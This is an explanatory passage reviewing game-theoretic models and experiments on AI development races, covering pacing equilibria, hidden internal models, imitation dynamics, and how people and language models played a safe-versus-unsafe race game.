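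The first of these results probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up. Devoting 25% of computing power to safety and 75% to capability leaves none for customers, which the model allows because it ignores the income from them. Gan also does not measure how well the audits would work, for instance whether an auditor would catch a dangerous system before release. The result about speed is more robust, because it follows from leaving each company's incentives unchanged. A pledge to go slowly would have the same weakness unless someone enforced it.

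### When self-interest favors a pause

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model of two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses gives up speed but causes no catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

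If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0, and C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and will race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of Tan's argument, relies on a similar preference when it describes states that would rather risk ruin than accept certain defeat. The cancellation effect doesn't depend on that preference, since it holds however large D is.

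For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the value of a safe win | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, twice as much uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. Uncertainty helps because a state that cuts safety then gains less from it.

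A lead also lowers the value of C above which both states pause. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice. If C is above about 1.4, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The rival still races until C passes about 3.6, above which both pause without needing to trust each other. For evenly matched states, that threshold is 8.9. Even if the laggard races while the leader pauses, the total risk is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

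The model favors a pause in some ways, because it treats pausing as perfectly safe and assumes that the loser stops work after the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might continue, which would change both the risk and the best strategy.

They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing public warnings by leading researchers in 2023, the safety summit at Bletchley Park that year and the government AI safety institutes that followed. Tan draws the opposite conclusion, pointing out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. Neither observation tests a model. The summit and institutes show that governments are concerned, but not that any of them puts C above a threshold, and the race could have accelerated because the expected prize grew faster than the fear of catastrophe.

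### What one player's restraint changes

A player facing a committed racer should hold back if

fall in total risk × badness of catastrophe > loss of expected winnings

In the moratorium model, a state that pauses against an equal still wins about 18% of the time, and those wins are safe. Its pause therefore cuts the total risk from 15% to 12.3%, but it also cuts the state's expected winnings from 0.425 to 0.182, a loss of 0.243. Pausing alone is worthwhile if 0.027 × C exceeds 0.243, which gives the threshold of 8.9.

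If the pause did not reduce the risk, and the AI was 15% likely to cause a catastrophe whoever won, the left-hand side would be zero and no value of C would be large enough. This is Tan's result, because the players in that model cannot lower the danger by holding back. The two papers differ because Roussel and colleagues' players can lower it, here by 2.7 percentage points, and a large enough catastrophe makes even that small reduction decisive.

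In Gan's model, restraint changes the risk much more, and self-interested developers still race. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. But its own chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. The better chance of survival doesn't make up for this loss, because a catastrophe can cost the developer no more than its own future profits. Roussel and colleagues' C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be, has no such limit.

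That is the answer for a company seeking profit. A developer that wants the lowest total risk would consider only the reduction in risk, not its expected winnings. Such a developer should hold back in both Gan's model and the moratorium model, even against rivals committed to racing. In Tan's basic model, it has no reason to prefer racing or holding back, because the risk is the same whoever deploys. Racing reduces risk only when the developer's AI would be safer than the rival's even if rushed, which is a premise of the overtaking argument.

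Researchers also disagree about whether an agreement could work. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to succeed because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and Gan expects developers to break a pledge to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, trust is the main obstacle once C passes the lower threshold. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

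Some leaders of AI companies say they would support a pause if their competitors paused too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and find that a greater danger does end a race sooner, provided that each firm can see at once when the other stops.

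## When rivals can hold each other to a slower pace

A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did the same needs a reason to expect that they will, and that they won't speed up again a month later. A law could provide that reason, or the rivals' own interests could, if each company knew that speeding up would restart a race it would rather avoid.

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than work on the risks can keep up. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast". Later that month Fudenberg and Koh responded with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model of when two companies interested only in profit would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

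### Two companies and a moving threshold

At every moment, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a company that races for two units of time gains two units of capability. Each company can pause and restart whenever it likes, and immediately sees what the other is doing.

A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle at a given time. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The danger depends only on the more capable company. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the threshold. Once its capability is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the company gets further above the threshold. If development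 pauses above the threshold, the hazard remains until safety work catches up.

A company's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and falls at rate b with its rival's. Since a is larger than b, both companies earn more when they advance together. Each tries to maximize its total expected future profit, discounted at rate r.

The worked example here uses the illustrative values a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. The unit of time has no fixed length. If it were ten years, the discount rate would be 30% a year and a hazard of 0.9 would mean a risk of about 9% a year.

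### The effective hazard

A stream of profits that shrinks at a steady rate x, after discounting, is worth 1/x times its starting level. If both companies pace along the threshold, their profits grow at g(a − b), or 0.5, and discounting takes off 3. The stream shrinks at 2.5 and is worth 0.4:

V(pace) = 1 / [r − g(a − b)]

If both developers race from the threshold, profits grow twice as fast but may end at any time. If the hazard of their ending is constant, expected discounted profits shrink at a rate of r − a + b plus the hazard, and V(race) is 1 divided by that rate. At a hazard of 0.9, V(race) is 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

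The hazard may also climb as the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one:

Effective hazard = 1 / V(race) − (r − a + b)

The effective hazard is an average of the hazards the racers face, with more weight on the early ones because later profits are discounted and the companies are less likely to survive to collect them. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 3.2 for each unit of time spent racing. The effective hazard is only 0.9, which the actual hazard passes after 0.28 units of time.

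### Three ranges of danger

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, if two companies are level, they race up to the threshold and then move along it together. If one is behind, it races until it catches up, and the leader slows down to let it do so whenever slowing down benefits the leader.

They look for equilibria in which neither company could gain by switching strategy from any starting position, including ones that play would never reach. Which strategies pass this test depends on the effective hazard:

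| Effective hazard | Equilibria among the two strategies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is each company's net gain when both speed up. Moving from speed g to speed 1 adds (1 − g)a to a company's profit growth, and the rival's matching move subtracts (1 − g)b. If the hazard is smaller than this net gain, both companies prefer racing to pacing and would not keep a promise to slow down.

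The upper cutoff is (1 − g)a, the growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than that, a company with a small lead would rather stay on the threshold for a while than race above it, even against a rival that never slows down, so racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

"Only" applies to the two strategies in the table. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that, below the lower cutoff, companies that start level can't keep pacing in any equilibrium where they respond just to their current positions. Strategies that also respond to past behavior are harder to rule out. The proof that every equilibrium with such strategies ends in a race holds only if future profits count for very little. With the example's growth rates, the discount rate and the effective hazard would have to add up to more than 5, but below the lower cutoff they add up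 to less than 3.5, so the proof doesn't apply there.

### The same slowdown can pay or fail

At an effective hazard of 0.9, both strategies are equilibria, so the companies are in a stag hunt.

Suppose one company is exactly on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. Racing from the start would bring the leader 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If the leader instead slows to the speed of the threshold while the rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. Slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then starts pacing, but 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race as well.

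The leader slows down in both cases. Whether the slowdown succeeds depends on what the rival does after catching up, and the leader has to decide before it knows what that will be. If the slowdown fails, the leader has given up its lead for only 0.2 units of safety.

However, the leader loses only about 1.5% of the value of racing if it slows down and is wrong about its rival, and it gains about 7% if it is right. If the rival is certain to follow one strategy or the other, the leader should slow down when it thinks the rival is more than 17% likely to be a pacer. With a lead of 0.2 instead of 0.1, that threshold rises to 48%, because the leader gives up more by slowing down and waits longer for the benefit.

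This result makes the industry's public statements more important than they would seem from the payoffs alone. Between the cutoffs, a company can change the outcome by convincing its rival that it will keep to the slower pace, even if the technology, the profits and the law stay the same. Claims that the race is inevitable can just as easily lead companies to race.

### Why more danger makes cooperation easier

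The hazard lowers the value of racing and has no effect on the value of pacing, because companies on the threshold never face it. With a constant hazard, the example gives:

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 |

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe did not discourage racing, because holding back could not reduce the danger. In this model, the companies can eliminate the danger by staying on the threshold together, and the leader can do so alone for a time.

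Faster safety work also helps, because companies give up less by keeping to a threshold that moves quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 moves from the middle range to the range where pacing is the only equilibrium. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, because racing companies then move above the threshold so slowly that the hazard takes a long time to build up.

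Patience matters only if the hazard grows during a race. A patient company then gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages, so it is more willing to keep to a slower pace. If the hazard is constant, later stages are no more dangerous than earlier ones, and the cutoffs are the same at any discount rate.

### How the threat of a race keeps companies in line

A company that breaks away from joint pacing hopes to gain a lead. The simplest way to deny it one is a grim trigger, a strategy in which both companies pace until either departs from the pace, then race forever. Because the rival responds at once, the company that breaks away ends up in a race with no lead. At a hazard of 0.9, this leaves it with a future worth 0.345 instead of 0.4.

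A threat works only if the company that makes it would carry it out. Up to the upper cutoff, a company would carry out a threat to race, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)a, a grim trigger can keep two level companies pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each company as racing. They prove this for a wide class of profit functions, so it does not depend on the constant growth rates in the example.

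Above the upper cutoff, the threat of an endless race is no longer credible, but the companies don't need it because the danger is enough to deter them from racing. At a constant hazard of 1.2, a company that raced forever while its rival kept pacing would get about 0.37, less than the 0.4 it would get if both paced.

The weakness of a grim trigger is that it punishes both sides. Once a race has started at a hazard of 0.9, each company would get more by agreeing to forget the breach and pace again. If both expect to forgive, the threat deters much less. In the model, neither company breaks away by accident or misreads its rival's speed, but real companies could do either, and a single mistake would then start a permanent race.

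The pacing strategy is more forgiving. A company that falls behind races only until it has caught up, and then both companies return to the threshold. Because it starts racing as soon as it falls behind, its rival can't open up a lead. Both kinds of enforcement rely on a fast response, but pacing also lets the companies recover from a mistake.

Cooperation between companies can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which two companies take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. This requires the companies to be more patient than the main example assumes. With a discount rate of 1.2 and a constant hazard of 0.6, the first turn lasts four units of time and carries a 91% chance of disaster. The companies accept this risk because they expect enormous profits if they survive. The arrangement is rational for a company that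 maximizes profit, but its total risk of catastrophe is far higher than that of pacing.

The companies can run only so much risk together. If one pauses, only the other can push capability further above the threshold, and a disaster would end that company's profits too. Each is therefore partly protected by its rival's self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive a minimum payoff that every equilibrium must provide, and then a ceiling on the chance of disaster by any given date. The ceiling applies when r is above a and safety advances at more than half of full speed, so it does not cover the main example, where g is exactly half.

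### Leaders that race on

Two companies following the pacing strategy do not always end up pacing. If capability is already well above the threshold, they race.

Two equally capable companies that are already above the threshold may keep racing, because stopping would mean waiting for safety to catch up. While they wait, their profits stop growing and the hazard continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, which corresponds to a capability 0.06 above the threshold. If they are 0.2 above it, waiting is worth about 0.29 and racing 0.345, so they race until disaster strikes. They would have kept to a safe pace if they had started from the threshold.

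This can also happen above the upper cutoff, where pacing is the only one of the two strategies that is an equilibrium. At a hazard of 1.2, the longest wait that two level companies will accept is still only about 0.19 units. On the ten-year scale, the two limits are roughly 15 and 22 months. Companies therefore have a weaker reason to keep an agreement to slow down if they make it after capability has moved far ahead of safety than if they make it early.

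A leader may also keep racing because its rival is too far behind. In the earlier example, the leader is on the threshold and faces a constant hazard of 0.9. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader gains by slowing down when its lead is 0.1, but not when its lead is above about 0.29, because it would spend a long time losing its advantage before joint pacing began. A distant rival has this effect only below the upper cutoff. Above it, a leader on the threshold slows down however far behind its rival is.

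If the hazard rises with distance, a leader sometimes races a little further before it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case in which safety advances at a rate of 0.9 and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff. The leader goes further above the threshold, stops while its rival catches up, waits with the rival for safety to arrive, and then paces. From outside, the first stage would be hard to distinguish from a refusal to cooperate.

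### Hidden models and late discovery

The threat of a race deters a company from speeding up only if its rival would find out in time. Frontier developers use new models internally before they release them, and sometimes never release them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources on models that some staff think are too powerful ever to release.

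Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A company's rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when profits and risk begin. If a company secretly starts racing, its rival keeps to the slower pace for L units of time. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the first company has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps until disaster strikes.

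For a constant hazard λ, let k stand for r − a + gb + λ. The value of breaking away is then

V(break away) = (1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) / (r − a + b + λ)

The first part covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the open race that follows. At a hazard of 0.9, k is 2.4 and the last denominator is 2.9. With no lag, breaking away is worth 0.345, as before. With a lag of 0.3 it is worth 0.382, and with a lag of 1 it is worth 0.410, which is more than the 0.4 from pacing. Breaking away and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61.

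Lower hazards leave much less room:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

At a hazard of 0.6, racing is worth only 4% less than pacing, and a small head start makes up the difference. At 0.9, racing is worth 14% less, so a company would need a much longer period in secret. On the ten-year scale, the longest lags are about ten and a half months at a hazard of 0.6 and six years at 0.9. We can't tell from the model whether the actual gap between internal and public systems is too long, because that depends on growth rates and hazards that nobody has measured.

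Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard. If a company is level with a rival that always races, it cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival alone then determines how far capability is above the threshold.

These numbers are based on the assumption that a hidden system is harmless until its release. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. If hidden systems are dangerous too, the numbers could change. A secret racer would face the hazard before gaining anything extra, so it would have less to gain from breaking the agreement. But disaster could also come before the rival knew that the agreement had failed.

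A company can also use a hidden model to help build the next one. Fudenberg and Koh cap every company's speed at 1, so the lead of a company that races in secret stops growing once its rival responds. If a better internal model raised the top speed, the lead could keep growing, and even a short delay before the rival responds might be too long for the two to hold each other to a slower pace.

Companies can make a slower pace easier to sustain by showing their internal progress earlier, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. A rule could also require them to reveal some of it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company may use a model to build the next one until that model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. This adds public release to the waiting period that Amodei had suggested. In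 the lag model, the rule would make it harder for a company to build one hidden generation on top of another, but the company could still develop its next system in secret by other means.

### A rival that might never stop

The overtaking argument starts from a reckless rival, but neither company discussed so far has been reckless. Fudenberg and Koh consider a reckless rival in *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier. In their model, two companies advance at full speed until they stop, and a company that has stopped can never restart. The risk comes only from pushing capability further, so it ends once both companies have stopped.

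If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, but later than it would without competition. In one example, a company whose rival made no progress would stop once the cumulative risk of disaster reached about 44%. Two equally advanced companies may continue until it reaches about 78%.

The problem is worse when companies learn late that a rival has stopped. The first to stop falls behind while its rival continues, and both remain in danger until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. With a shorter delay, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium, but each company would prefer to stop second.

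Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that the other is a type that will never stop. They study a case in which each would stop immediately if it knew the other would too. The result depends on how much the companies trust each other:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both companies are in fact willing to stop.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster.
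- With high trust, two companies that are willing to stop will almost certainly do so.

A reckless rival can therefore cause a catastrophe without existing. It is enough that each company thinks the other may be one.

Faster detection does not always help either. At intermediate levels of trust, it can lead a company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops first, so stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again when detection is fast enough. At these levels of trust, partial transparency could therefore do harm even though full transparency would help.

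### Two firms, one threshold and a shared estimate

The theorems in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cover exactly two companies, but there are more at the frontier. A third company that races is enough to bring back the danger, since the hazard depends on the most capable company rather than the average. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra companies can also speed up a race. More encouragingly, the proof in *Racing to Ruin* that a race ends at a definite point extends to any number of companies, provided that each can see at once when any other stops. That condition is hard to meet with many companies in several countries.

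In the model, the companies also know where the safety threshold is. In practice, nobody knows the highest level of capability that is safe this year. If two companies estimate it differently, the one with the higher estimate will believe it is keeping to a safe pace while its rival believes it is racing. A grim trigger would then start a race that neither had chosen.

In the model, the threshold rises at speed g whatever the companies do, but real developers decide how much computing power to devote to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario, without delaying capability. Such a shift would raise g and so make pacing easier to sustain. But if safety researchers need the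 newest models to make progress, slowing capability also lowers g, which works against pacing.

Disagreement about the hazard causes a similar problem. Suppose one company believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The first values a race at 0.345 and would pace. The second values a race at 0.417, more than the 0.4 it would get from pacing, so it races. Better evidence of danger would help, but only if it convinced the less worried company.

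Finally, the companies count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. In the example, at a constant hazard of 0.4, profit alone favors a race. Joint pacing would be the better choice if each company also counted other losses from a disaster and valued them at more than about 35% of what the company is worth when it paces.

In this model, a developer that wanted only the lowest total risk would never race above the threshold. Its AI would be no safer than its rival's at the same capability, and reaching a level first would not stop the rival from reaching it too, so the overtaking argument does not apply. The model does not cover what a developer should do if its own AI really would be safer.

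## What people and AI models do in experimental races

In most models of AI races, each developer works out its best response to its rivals. Real companies may instead copy whatever seems to work for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers that copy each other in this way, and researchers have since had people and AI models play a version of it.

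### How unsafe strategies spread by imitation

In this race, two teams compete over many rounds of development. Each round, a team can play Safe, which has a cost and moves it at speed 1, or Unsafe, which avoids the cost and moves it at a higher speed, s. The teams share a small benefit each round in proportion to their speeds, and the team that finishes first gets a much larger prize. But a team that always plays Unsafe has a probability p of losing everything, and a team that plays it half the time has half that risk.

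A hundred simulated players meet in pairs. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and some start Safe and then copy their opponent's last move. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another's. The better the other has done, the more likely the player is to copy its strategy.

If the prize is large and close, the costs and benefits of single rounds hardly matter. If s is 1.5 and two safe teams facing each other each get a payoff of 1, two unsafe teams each get 1.5(1 − p), because they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but lose it with probability p. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so it gets 3(1 − p) and the safe team gets almost nothing.

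| Risk from always playing Unsafe (p) | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

At a risk of 20%, both teams do best if both are unsafe. At 50% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 70% in a stag hunt. Even in the stag hunt, imitation usually leads the population to unsafe play, because a player that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe team gets an average payoff of 0.675 by playing Unsafe and 0.5 by playing Safe.

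When p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, two teams do better if both play safe. Imitation favors safe play only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone. With five teams, its upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins the prize.

When the risk of disaster is below 33%, unsafe development is best for everyone in the model, but the model includes only the teams' earnings. A 30% risk of a disaster that also harmed the public would be much harder to defend. The conclusion also depends on the race being short. If the prize is far off, earnings from single rounds matter more, and players can become more cautious than is best for them as a group.

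Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster wipes out the safe team's earnings too. In a short race this changes very little, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has hardly any earnings to lose. But the worst result in the model is earning nothing, so developers that considered a catastrophe much worse than bankruptcy might respond differently.

### Players with unequal numbers of rivals

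In the original model, every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players on networks. The results barely change on a square grid, where each player races against its four neighbors. On a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many links and most players have few, unsafe play becomes less common in much of the dilemma zone.

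This benefit depends on how players measure success. In the main simulations, they compare total payoffs from all their races, so they are very likely to copy a successful hub. If they compare the average payoff per race, the results are close to those on the grid.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected players always play Safe. In a short race in the dilemma zone, this moved many of the others towards safety. In a long race, fixing only the best-connected player out of a thousand was usually enough to convert the whole population. That is encouraging for a prominent developer that hopes to lead by example, as Amodei does with his Race to the Top. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and nearly all of them compete with each other, so their race is closer to the original model, in which no player is a hub.

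### A race that people played for money

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Races therefore lasted about nine rounds on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last.

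A Safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. The choices also earned points in each round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from dividing 4 points in proportion to speed, then subtracting 1 point from each safe company. If both companies are safe, each gets 2 points and keeps 1. If only one is safe, it gets 1.6 points and keeps 0.6, while the unsafe company gets 2.4 and keeps them all.

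Unsafe is the dominant strategy in every round because it earns a company more whatever the other company does (2.4 rather than 1.0, or 2.0 rather than 0.6). Two unsafe companies also earn more in a round than two safe ones, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma.

The danger comes only at the end of the race, when the company that is ahead wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they are level. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser faces no risk of a setback and keeps its points from the rounds.

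The final risk changes the game. A player who makes the same choice in every round can expect these totals:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, always playing Unsafe is better than always playing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt. But participants could also switch between rounds, which gave them a reason to play Unsafe occasionally even when an all-out race was a very bad bet. By choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, a player could take the whole prize from a rival who always played Safe, and the risk of a setback would be only 10% even with a maximum of 90%.

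### What moved people to play Unsafe

People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

Attitudes to risk did not explain the choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

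In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the clearest pattern was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. After an Unsafe opening move, the odds of later Unsafe choices were about a third higher, though this link weakened once the analysis included the previous round.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This effect was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis excluded opening moves. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The effect of position is also hard to separate from players' own tendencies, because people who often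 play Unsafe tend to get ahead.

The estimated link between a player's choice and the rival's last move also depends on the statistical method. In the main analysis, players who had just chosen Safe had 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The model the researchers had planned in advance gives a factor of only 1.3 after allowing for some pairs being more aggressive throughout, and that result could be due to chance. People may respond to their rivals, but this experiment does not establish how strongly.

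### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the two-company race. Each model raced against copies of itself, with 60 players per model. Most of the models were small and cheap rather than their makers' strongest.

The table gives the share of choices that were Unsafe. A dash means no exact figure is available. The last three columns cover whole races, but the figures for people exclude the opening round.

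| Player | First five rounds, all risk levels | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 84% | 71% | 63% |
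| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average of 33% implies that it rarely chose Unsafe at 60% either. The imitation model also predicts a sharp drop if players respond strongly to payoffs, but the drop comes between 60% and 90%. Its simulated players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People responded far less to the risk, and Fernández Domingos and Han could match their behavior only by assuming that players have a weak tendency to copy success and often experiment.

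GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted every player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the size of its lead or deficit.

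Instructions made a much larger difference. The researchers told some models how cautious or bold their company's executive was, on a six-level scale. Models played Unsafe more often under the boldest executive than under the most cautious one, by 51 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. A model's behavior without such instructions is therefore a poor guide to what it would do for a company that told it how much risk to accept.

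The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but chose it up to a third of the time in other stories with the same rules. Larger models probably follow the game better, but Pham and colleagues did not test them.

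### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model showed the steady increase that one might expect from Han and colleagues' larger dilemma zone.

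The comparison cannot isolate the effect of extra rivals, because adding companies also changes the payoffs. The companies still share 4 points a round, and each one that plays Safe still gives up 1. If all play Safe, each earns 0.33 points a round with three companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. The models' instructions were also longer when there were more rivals.

Without instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With the boldest instructions, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). Pham and colleagues think this may be because a model that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be leading. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

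### From the laboratory to companies

The 100-point prize was worth £2, and participants could earn a bonus of at most £5. A company deciding whether to drop a safeguard may have billions of dollars at stake and teams of people to study the decision, so it might respond much more strongly to a 90% risk than someone playing a 20-minute online game. But larger prizes could also make it more willing to gamble. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

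The setback is a more serious difference because it affects only a winner who has taken risks. A player who expects the rival to be reckless can avoid all danger by staying behind. At a maximum risk of 90%, a good strategy is to start Safe, copy the rival's Unsafe moves, and remain half a step back. If the hazard were shared, staying behind would not protect the player. The experiment shows how people compete for a prize. It cannot test the overtaking argument or show what people would do to reduce the total risk of catastrophe, because winning does not protect anyone else from the rival's mistakes.

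Players also saw exactly what their rival had done after every round, whereas frontier developers often have to react to what they suspect.

Finally, the players could not talk or make agreements. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner that nearly always opened by cooperating. Communication was the main influence on whether people cooperated, and a single conversation before the game was enough to have an effect. Once they could talk, nobody followed a strategy of always defecting. Rivals in a frontier race might be less trusting, but the experimental races probably make cooperation look harder than it is when people can talk.

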